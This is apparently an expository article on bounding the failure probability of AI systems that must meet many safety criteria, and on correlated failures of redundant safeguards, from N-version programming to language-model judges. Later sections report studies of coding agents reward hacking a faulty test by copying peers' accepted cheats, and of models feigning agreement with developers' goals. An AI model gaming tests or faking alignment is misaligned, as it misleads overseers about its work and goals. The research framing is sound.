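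A more serious error occurs if the surrogates miss a failure region entirely. They then predict safety there with low estimated uncertainty, so the method adds no runs nearby and the estimate settles too low. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) reports such underestimates when the surrogate had missed failure modes (Kriging is another name for Gaussian-process modelling). Moustapha and colleagues recommend a larger or more widely spread initial set of sample points for systems with complicated failure regions or very small failure probabilities. In problems with few input variables, they spread the initial set over five standard deviations on either side of each mean, so that some of the first runs are likely to fail.

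## A learned system that must meet many safety criteria

A structural engineer can usually calculate the probability of each failure from equations for loads and strengths, but the developer of a language model has only prompts, answers and verdicts on the answers. If violating any one of m criteria counts as failure, the model is a series system, so every bound on the probability of a union applies to it. The usefulness of these bounds depends on how the developer collected the verdicts.

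| Method | What it needs | Are pass/fail verdicts enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count | Verdicts on every criterion for every test case | Yes |
| Simple bounds | p_i for each criterion | Yes |
| Ditlevsen and Hunter bounds | p_i, and p_ij for pairs | Yes |
| Linear programming | Any mix of these, including limits such as p_ij ≤ 0.01 | Yes |
| First-order approximation | A continuous margin for each criterion, and a known input distribution in usable coordinates | No |

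The first-order approximation suits some neural controllers. An engineer can state a distribution for wind and sensor noise, and one simulated run gives the clearance, speed and braking force. Counting the runs that violate any criterion therefore takes no extra simulation, and the approximation is useful only when failures are too rare to count. Showing that P_F is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure, whereas a search for 20 design points may take a few thousand. The approximation can be inaccurate if the limit-state surfaces are curved or the search misses a design point, and both can easily happen with a neural network.

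### All rates must refer to the same inputs

All the bounds, including the simple ones, require the p_i to refer to the same distribution of inputs. If one team measures p_1 on plain requests and another measures p_2 on disguised ones, there may be no distribution on which the model has both rates, and then P_F is undefined.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of model. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on harmful requests. They rewrote some requests as elaborate tasks that prescribe a role, a format and a tone, while keeping the harmful aim. Every model gave unsafe answers more often on the rewritten set, by factors from 1.9 to 8.4 (median 5.3).

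A developer who measures how often a model fails each criterion on plain requests and on disguised ones can calculate its failure rates for any mix of the two. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions on 0.1% of plain requests and 0.5% of disguised ones. If there are nine plain requests for every disguised one, the failure probability p_i for this criterion is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.14%.

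Li and colleagues report that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered unsafely on 20.1% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and on 13.7% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each rate refers only to prompts on its own topic, so neither is a value of p_i. The rates for all 11 topics add up to well over 100%. The overall failure rate is their average, weighted by each topic's share of the prompts.

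The fraction of all prompts that concern a given topic and receive an unsafe answer is the topic's share of prompts times the unsafe-answer rate on that topic. If 5% of prompts concern self-harm and the model answers 20.1% of those unsafely, unsafe answers to self-harm prompts occur on 0.05 × 20.1% = 1.0% of all prompts. When every prompt has exactly one topic, these failures are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to exactly P_F.

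### Counting the union directly

If reviewers check every answer against every criterion, the developer can calculate the share of answers that violate at least one, and no bound can improve on that figure. Li and colleagues take this approach. They give each prompt its own list of possible harms, 4.5 on average, and call an answer unsafe if it causes any listed harm and no exemption applies.

A Microsoft data set shows what the bounds would have given without this count. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 answers from two OpenAI models for four harms:

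| Harm | Harmful answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 37 | 2.96% |
| Self-harm | 18 | 1.44% |
| Sexual | 58 | 4.64% |
| Violence | 33 | 2.64% |
| **At least one** | **141** | **11.28%** |

The four counts add up to 146, so the simple bounds are 4.64% and 11.68%. The true share is close to the upper bound because few answers were harmful in more than one way.

Hu and colleagues don't give counts for pairs of harms, but the totals restrict them. The 141 harmful answers have 146 labels, five more than one each. The number of joint failures of pairs is smallest, at five, when five answers have two harms each. It is largest, at nine, when one answer has all four harms (six pairs) and another has three (three pairs). For the lower bound, subtracting all the pairs from 146 leaves at least 137. For the upper bound, the average spanning tree contains half of the pair total, which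 is at least 2.5. Counts are whole numbers, so some tree removes at least three, leaving at most 143. The best pair bounds therefore lie between 137 and 143 answers, or 10.96% and 11.44%, whatever the missing counts are.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the unknown overlap does. Hu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 9.64% to 13.15% for the share of harmful answers, about seven times as wide as the widest possible pair interval. More test cases would therefore help more than better overlap data, which would add almost nothing.

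Errors in the verdicts matter even more. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the same answers with a published rubric. It assigned 303 harm labels, of which 70 matched the 146 from human reviewers. With those 303 labels, the sum of the p_i would have been 24.2% instead of 11.7%. DeepSeek V3.1 assigned about 121 labels, for a sum of 9.7%. A developer who used its verdicts would have reported an upper bound below the true failure rate.

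The prompt-specific lists of Li and colleagues reduce such errors. Their best automated judge agreed with people on 95.3% of 236 answers when it used these lists, and on 87.3% when it had only general instructions. Disagreement on about 5% of answers is still too much for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%.

### When criteria have separate tests

Bounds become useful when no single set of answers has been judged on every criterion. This can happen because different teams test different criteria, or because a developer knows some rates only from another organisation's publication. Another common reason is that reviewers are specialists, since a doctor can check a dose but not computer code.

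Separate *rare-event samplers*, such as importance sampling, cause the same problem. Each concentrates on the failures of one criterion, so its runs are a poor sample for any other. The failing inputs it finds are still valuable, because reviewers can check them against the other criteria. If 8% of the properly weighted failures of criterion i also violate criterion j, then p_ij = 0.08p_i. (ALOE uses such inputs to estimate the union itself.)

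Pair bounds help when the criteria's test sets only partly overlap. If one set of answers has been judged on every criterion, the developer can count the answers that fail at least one and doesn't need the bounds.

Hunter's upper bound for 20 criteria needs the joint failure probabilities of only 19 pairs, provided the pairs form a tree. A developer can choose pairs that are likely to fail together, such as hate speech and discrimination, and have reviewers check both criteria on the same prompts. If the pairs are chosen poorly, the bound is still valid but hardly lower than the sum of the individual failure probabilities.

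The lower bound improves when joint failures are measured for all 190 pairs of the 20 criteria, which takes 21 test sets rather than 190. A classical combinatorial design places 21 items in 21 overlapping groups of five so that every pair appears together in exactly one group. Removing one item leaves 21 groups of four or five criteria that still cover every pair of the 20. Each reviewer then handles at most five criteria, and linear programming can also use the joint failures of triples within a group.

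### Twenty criteria and no failures

Test sets are finite, so a developer who sees no failures can't conclude that p_i is zero. Suppose a model must meet 20 criteria and reviewers check 10,000 random prompts on all of them without finding a violation. If the true failure probability were P_F, a result this good would have probability (1 − P_F)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

P_F ≤ 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

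The number of criteria doesn't appear. Each p_i is at most P_F, so the same limit holds for all 20 criteria together.

Now suppose each criterion has its own set of 10,000 prompts, again without a failure. One common calculation goes as follows:

1. Allow each of the 20 limits a probability of only 0.05/20 = 0.0025 of being wrong. This is the *Bonferroni correction*.
2. Solve (1 − p_i)^10,000 = 0.0025, which gives p_i ≤ 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.
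3. Add the 20 limits, which gives P_F ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻².

The result is 40 times the limit from the shared set. The calculation uses the union bound twice, for different events. In step 1, the events are errors in the limits, such as "the test of criterion 7 passed by luck", and their probability is taken over repeated draws of the test sets. This step only doubles each limit, from 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, because the limit grows logarithmically as the allowed probability of error shrinks. In step 3, the events are failures of the model on a random prompt, and adding their limits multiplies the result by 20.

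Most of this loss is avoidable if the 20 sets are independent random samples. The probability of seeing no failure in any of them is the product of the terms (1 − p_i)^10,000, which is at most exp(−10,000 Σp_i). If Σp_i were above 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, this probability would be below 0.05. So Σp_i ≤ 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and the same bound holds for P_F because P_F can't exceed Σp_i.

| Test design | Answers needed | Verdicts needed | 95% limit on P_F |
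|---|---|---|---|
| One set, checked on all 20 criteria | 10,000 | 200,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 separate sets, limits corrected and added | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| 20 independent sets, failures pooled | 200,000 | 200,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second and third rows use the same data. Adding the limits assumes that all 20 p_i could be at their highest plausible values at once. That is very unlikely, since 20 criteria with p_i = 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ would produce about 120 failures in 200,000 answers.

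Pooling still works when a few failures occur. With three failures in total, the limit on Σp_i rises to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. If the sets differ in size and show no failures, the limit is about 3.0 divided by the number of prompts in the smallest set. With one set of 1,000 prompts and nineteen of 10,000, the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻³, because all the risk could lie in the criterion tested with the fewest prompts.

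The pooled limit requires independent test sets but allows any dependence between the failures. The corrected limits hold even if the test sets overlap in unknown ways, so they are the safer choice when it is unclear how another team drew its prompts.

Pooling requires each team's counts of prompts and failures. If the 20 teams publish only that each p_i is below 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, the union bound on the probability that at least one limit is wrong is 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even if the tests are independent and each limit holds with exactly 95% probability, all 20 hold together with a probability of only 0.95²⁰ = 36%. Teams should therefore publish the counts alongside the limit.

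Combining separate tests of components is an old statistical problem. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) traces it to A. Madansky's 1965 work on series and parallel systems with pass/fail tests. That work and its early successors relied on approximations, which do not establish how often the confidence limits hold in small samples.

All these limits assume that the developer finalized the model before testing it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a system's operating point after seeing the test results, so that the system passes, can make it look more reliable than it is. For example, a developer makes this mistake by trying 100 filter thresholds on one test set and reporting the one without failures.

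### Controlling several risks at once

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a way to choose such settings without losing the guarantee, and to control several risks together. Let R_l be the risk for criterion l, for example its failure probability, and let α_l be the highest acceptable value. The procedure is:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the test data.
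2. For each setting and each risk, calculate a *p-value*. If the risk really exceeds α_l, the p-value falls below any given level u with probability at most u.
3. For each setting, keep the largest of its p-values.
4. Accept the settings whose largest p-value is small enough, after correcting for the number of settings.

Step 4 corrects for the number of settings, not the number of risks. If one of a setting's risks exceeds its limit, the setting is accepted only if every risk has a small p-value, including the one that is too high. This happens with probability at most u. Adding more risks can only make acceptance harder. The bound holds regardless of how the p-values depend on one another, so the same answers can be used for all the risks.

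This also applies to the 20 separate tests. A developer who decides in advance to certify the model only if every p_i passes a test of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ needs no Bonferroni correction across criteria. A false certificate would require a bad criterion to pass its own test, which has a probability of at most 5%. The correction is necessary when the developer wants to calculate a separate limit for each criterion from the data and have all the limits hold together.

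With 100 candidate settings and a Bonferroni correction, each setting must pass at level 0.05/100. If a setting produces no failures in 10,000 prompts, the test can then bound its failure rate at 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ without the correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues often avoid this weaker bound by testing settings in a fixed order, such as strictest filter to loosest, and stopping at the first that doesn't pass. This allows each test to use the full 5% level.

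In one experiment, an image classifier could either reject an unfamiliar picture or return a set of possible labels. It was allowed to reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures and to omit the correct label for at most 1% of those it accepted. The probability of breaking either limit could be at most 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, one version of the procedure broke a limit 10% of the time, the maximum permitted.

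The second limit in that experiment applies only to accepted pictures, so the two limits cover different inputs. If either error counts as a failure, the probability of failure is R_1 + (1 − R_1)R_2, which is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%.

Limiting the risks separately to α_1, …, α_m guarantees only that P_F ≤ α_1 + … + α_m, as in risk allocation. A developer who wants to limit P_F directly should define a single loss that equals 1 when an answer violates at least one criterion, and control that loss. Every calibration answer then needs a verdict on every criterion.

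*NL2RCtrl* (2026) uses a single loss for controllers built from written requirements. A program translates the requirements into a formal specification and constructs a controller that satisfies it, or abstains. The loss is 1 if the program issues a controller whose specification doesn't guarantee everything the user intended, and 0 otherwise. One mistranslated requirement is enough for a loss of 1, so the risk covers the union of the individual failures. The risk may overstate the chance of failure, since a controller can happen to meet a requirement that its specification omits. It also doesn't give a separate failure rate for each requirement, which an engineer would need to find the weak one.

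Other successors make it easier to search over many settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) focuses its tests on settings that no alternative beats on every objective. In *MultiRisk* (2025), Joshi, Sun and colleagues found that this doesn't help in their problem, where every setting meets that condition, and that correcting for multiple tests makes the result too cautious. They also discuss a 2025 method by Andéol and colleagues for three risks, in which one threshold affects all three.

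Joshi and colleagues arrange filters for a language model in order of priority. The first might withhold an answer whose danger score is too high, and the second might request a new answer if the original lacks variety. Only the first filter triggered acts. Each filter has a limit on the penalty its actions can incur, and the method sets the thresholds one after another, making each as strict as its limit allows.

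Only one filter acts on any answer, so the union bound is exact. With budgets of 2% for withholding and 3% for asking again, the filters change at most 5% of answers, and exactly 5% if both budgets are used up. However, the budgets don't limit how often a harmful answer gets past the filters. The guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets, whereas *Learn then Test* limits the probability that a particular calibration set leads to a bad choice.

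### How often violations coincide

The Microsoft answers rarely had more than one harm, but harms overlap much more in other data. *BeaverTails* (2023) collected answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and weakly safeguarded model, to prompts designed to provoke harm. Crowdworkers marked each answer for 14 categories of harm. The larger version of the data set has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 question-and-answer pairs, so each probability below is for a random annotation rather than a random pair.

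*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the number of annotations in each of 14 harm categories. The largest category, violence and incitement, has 88,589, or 26.5% of all annotations. The 14 counts add up to 312,266, or 93.5%. The simple bounds on the share of annotations that mark at least one harm are therefore 26.5% and 93.5%, and the actual share is 55.4%.

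| Data | Largest p_i | At least one harm | Product formula | Sum of the p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 harms | 4.6% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| *BeaverTails*, 14 harms | 26.5% | 55.4% | 63.9% | 93.5% |

The product formula, which assumes independence, gives a value well above the true one for *BeaverTails*. For the Microsoft data its value is too low by one answer, so a developer who used it as an upper bound there would have been wrong.

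The difference comes partly from the prompts. In the Microsoft set, 329 prompts were hateful, 106 concerned self-harm, 189 were sexual and 230 were violent. These sum to 854, the total number of harmful prompts, so no prompt had more than one harm. Annotators had written the prompts to cover the categories, and an answer to a prompt with one harm seldom adds another. Real users may well combine harms in one request. The joint probabilities p_ij therefore depend on the input distribution, just as the p_i do.

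Definitions matter too. In *BeaverTails*, the violence category includes detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force, so an answer can count as both "violence" and "non-violent unethical behavior". Hate speech and discrimination are also closely related. *BeaverTails* gives a correlation of 0.408 between them, which is enough to recover a joint probability. For two yes/no labels with correlation r,

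p_ij = p_ip_j + r√(p_i(1 − p_i)p_j(1 − p_j)).

If the coefficient holds for the larger data set, where the two rates are 9.0% and 8.0%, then p_ij = 3.9%, and nearly half of the annotations that mark discrimination also mark hate speech. Including this pair lowers the upper bound from 93.5% to 89.6% and leaves the lower bound at 26.5%. Closing the remaining gap between the bounds would take many more pairs.

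P_F equals Σp_i divided by the average number of violations per failing answer, because this ratio counts each failing answer once. The average is 146/141 = 1.04 for the Microsoft answers. In *BeaverTails*, 185,071 annotations mark at least one harm and carry 312,266 labels in total, an average of 1.69. A developer who knows the separate rates can estimate this average from a few hundred failing answers, but they must be a fair sample of all failures, not just of those that violate one criterion.

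### Dividing one criterion into several

The number of safety criteria is a choice, and it affects the simple upper bound even though the model and its failures stay the same.

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice on 1% of prompts. A cautious reviewer replaces this criterion with five similar ones, such as "unsafe dose" and "harmful treatment", and nearly every bad answer violates all five. Each new criterion has p_i = 1%, and each pair fails together on 0.99% of prompts. The simple upper bound rises from 1% to 5%. Replacing a criterion with k near-copies multiplies its contribution to the bound by k.

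The pair bounds account for the overlap between the nearly identical criteria. The upper bound is 5 × 1% − 4 × 0.99% = 1.04%. In the lower bound, the first criterion contributes 1%, the second contributes 0.01%, and the rest contribute nothing, for a total of 1.01%. If the criteria were exact copies, both bounds would equal 1%.

One of the prompts that Li and colleagues describe shows near-copies in real verdicts. It asks for a warm and humorous account of inhaling gas from cream canisters. The list for this prompt has four possible harms, S1 to S4, and Li and colleagues give the verdicts for seven models:

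| Model | Violations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | S2, S4 |
| GLM-5.2 | S1, S2, S4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | S1, S2, S4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | S1, S2, S3, S4 |
| Three others | None |

For a model picked at random from the seven, harms S1 to S4 have probabilities 3/7, 4/7, 1/7 and 4/7. These add up to 12/7, so the simple bounds on the probability of at least one harm are 4/7 and 1. S2 and S4 always occur together, and S1 and S3 never occur without them. With the harms in the order S2, S4, S1, S3, the Ditlevsen upper bound is (12 − 4 − 3 − 1)/7 = 4/7. The lower bound is also 4/7, so this is the exact probability.

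Splitting a category into parts does not change the total rate if the parts are mutually exclusive. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, label texts from Singapore in six categories, four of which have two levels of severity. Under "hateful", for instance, the lower level is discriminatory language and the higher one is hate speech. If each hateful text receives only one level, the two rates add up to the rate for the whole category. If hate speech also counts as discriminatory language, the sum counts every hate speech text twice.

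A developer could game the simple upper bound by merging criteria until the bound meets a target. Merging is legitimate if reviewers measure the merged criterion's failure rate directly, because that is the true rate at which at least one of the original criteria fails, but it still hides which one failed. Dividing criteria can make the requirements too strict when each criterion gets an equal share of the risk budget. Five near-copies of one criterion each receive a fifth of the budget, so the designer must make what is essentially a single failure five times rarer than necessary.

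### When harms add up

P_F treats an answer that violates three criteria like an answer that violates one. If the developer cares about the total harm instead, and the harms add, the calculation becomes simpler. Let c_i be the harm from violating criterion i, and let I_i equal 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise. The total harm on an input is Σc_iI_i, and its average is

Σ c_ip_i.

This sum is exact however the failures depend on each other. It requires no pair probabilities or shared test set, but all the p_i must refer to the same distribution of inputs. If some criteria are near-copies, the sum counts the same harm several times unless the developer divides c_i among them.

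In the earlier language-model example, suppose an invented dose (0.5% of prompts) does 10 units of harm, a leak of private data (0.2%) does 1, and dangerous instructions (0.1%) do 100. The average harm per prompt is then 0.05 + 0.002 + 0.1 = 0.152 units. Dangerous instructions are the rarest failure but account for about two thirds of the harm.

The sum overstates the harm if an answer is only as bad as its worst violation. *BeaverTails* gives a reason to doubt simple addition, since an answer with several harm labels was not necessarily less safe than one with a single label. The average of the worst harm does depend on overlap. With the harms in decreasing order, the worst harm is at least c_k whenever any of the first k failures happens, so its average is

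(c_1 − c_2)P(F_1) + (c_2 − c_3)P(F_1 ∪ F_2) + … + c_mP(F_1 ∪ … ∪ F_m).

Each probability is the probability of a union of failures, so the bounds apply to every term. In the example, dangerous instructions and invented doses occur together on 0.05% of prompts, so at least one of the two occurs on 0.55%. The earlier pair bounds put the probability p of any failure between 0.68% and 0.71%. The average worst harm per prompt is therefore 90 × 0.001 + 9 × 0.0055 + p, or about 146 to 147 units per 1,000 prompts.

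## Safeguards that fail only together

The language model with a filter, described earlier, is a parallel system. A developer can add more checks, such as a second model or a person who reviews each answer, so that a dangerous answer causes harm only if every check misses it.

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of the model's dangerous answers. Together they miss 0.01% of those answers if their misses are independent, but 1% if they both miss the same ones. When only the separate miss rates are known, the Fréchet upper bound on the joint miss rate is the smallest of them. Adding more checks that are no better than the first therefore doesn't lower the bound. How far the joint rate falls below it depends on how often the checks miss the same answers.

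### Difficulty as a common cause

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them side by side and takes the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written versions usually don't fail independently, although the method's supporters had assumed they would.

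Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If one picks two versions independently, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p = E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single version. The variance can't be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often, on average, as they would if they were independent. The two values are equal only if θ is the same on practically every input. A low failure rate is not enough.

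Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails with probability p = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and two versions fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 that independence would give. If the first version fails, the input must be one where θ is 0.1, so the second version fails with probability 0.1, not 0.01. Each further version reduces the joint probability by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Four versions all fail with probability 10⁻⁵, whereas independence would give 10⁻⁸. If θ equals 1 on some inputs, the joint probability cannot fall below the share of those inputs, however many versions there are.

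Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. They assumed that θ is zero on about 99% of inputs and at most 0.1 on the others, so that a single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Under these assumptions, 17 versions are needed to reduce the vote's failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

Their formula is an average over pairs drawn from one population, and a particular pair may never fail together. It also assumes that the same inputs are hard for all versions. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to versions A and B built by different methods. The probability that both fail is then p_Ap_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), and the covariance can be negative. If the tenth of inputs that is hard for A is easy for B, and vice versa, the two never fail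 together. Adding a check that tends to fail on different cases from the existing checks can therefore be more useful than adding a slightly more accurate check of the same kind.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

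Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The published counts also give the average probability that every program in a randomly chosen group fails on the same input:

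| Size of group | Measured | If independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Two programs | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 |
| Three programs | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7,000 |

The error from assuming independence grows quickly with the size of the group. A majority vote among three programs still failed about 19 times less often than a single program, but it would have failed more than 600 times less often if the programs had failed independently.

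Some of the shared faults were misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In later work, Knight and Leveson found that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code could also make programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee's model allows for this because θ(x) depends only on how hard the input is.

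The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA studies had never tested for independence, and that one UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated much of the design, which left little room for diversity.

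Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, which also rejected independence. One of their critics had taken part in it. But they claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, not that N-version programming was useless. In 2005, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk, still called fault correlation debatable.

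In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the 1986 specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faults concerned two of the 15 launch conditions, where many agents calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

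Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But more than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times and that the others could usually outvote. The published averages are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, voting would lower the average only from 157 failures to 131. A system that failed only when all three programs did would average about 20.

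### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company or shared a design.

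This agreement rate leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a joint failure probability. It matters most for a check that answers the question itself and raises an alarm if the two answers differ, because such a check misses an error only when it makes the same one. If both models are wrong on 5% of questions and agree on 60% of those, 3% of all questions get a wrong answer and no alarm. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them.

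Agreement can be higher still on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Their individual error rates guarantee only that this figure is at most 9.5%, the best model's error rate. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 0.003% of questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

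Difficulty seems to explain much of this dependence, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of correlation between errors in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Once the question is fixed, the remaining errors of two answers are practically uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.010 and 0.032, but across questions the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, averaging 30 answers reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about models that judge other models' work. If the judges' errors are positively correlated, adding more judges can't increase the independent evidence without limit.

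*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven safeguards around one model. The safeguards' misses were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the study could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Almost all of the correlation disappeared among cases of similar difficulty. For two safeguards that each miss 1% of cases, correlations in this range would mean a joint miss rate of 0.31% to 0.75%, which is 31 to 75 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

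Using models from different companies is not enough to establish independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls company labels weak evidence because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models, and again whenever one of them changes.

A full set of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often three or more checks fail together. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, every pair of events is independent, yet all three happen with probability 1/4. If the third event is "the coins differ" instead of "the coins match", the pairs are still independent, but the three can never all happen together.

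In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. Chen's prediction from the pairwise correlations was only 2.1% to 2.3%. It treated errors as correlated normal variables that cross a threshold, much like the margins in a first-order parallel system, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes language models' errors in the same way. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that pairwise correlations can't represent, such as a small group of questions that no model can answer. A wrong answer key would look the same in the data, so some of the 17 may not be real failures.

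### Errors that spread between agents

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two systems fail together because they meet the same hard input. Agents that read each other's work can also fail together because one copies the other. Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), using programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

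Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent in each network was a planted cheater. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share at that point was 12%.

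The 44% and 2% figures don't prove copying, because the agents with cheating neighbours were not a random sample. Vaid's smaller experiments provide causal evidence because they changed only what an agent saw. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. If two agents worked separately, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second saw the first's accepted cheat and copied it at the 94% rate, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time, close to the upper limit of 7%.

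An AI reviewer did not fully prevent cheating. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

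These results are a reason for developers who use several checks to withhold the other verdicts from each check until it has given its own. Checks then can't miss the same problem because one copied another, but they can still all miss a problem that is hard for each of them to detect.

### Alignment techniques with common failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to the methods developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend. Many companies describe their approach as *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection in case some fail. Ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, and 0.1 if their failures are perfectly correlated.

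Dung and Mai examine seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. In one, a model learns early in training to feign agreement with its developers' goals. In another, judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels all fit easily into current training, and they share five of the seven failure modes.

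Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure modes. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Representation engineering* directly changes a model's internal activity. According to Dung and Mai's table, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. They therefore recommend research on combining the two. They also argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve priority over a more reliable one with common failure modes.

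A condition that defeats every layer acts as a cut set by itself. If it has probability 0.01 and the ten layers are otherwise independent, each with an overall failure probability of 0.1, then all ten fail with probability about 0.01, rather than the 10⁻¹⁰ expected under full independence. Adding more layers hardly changes this probability.

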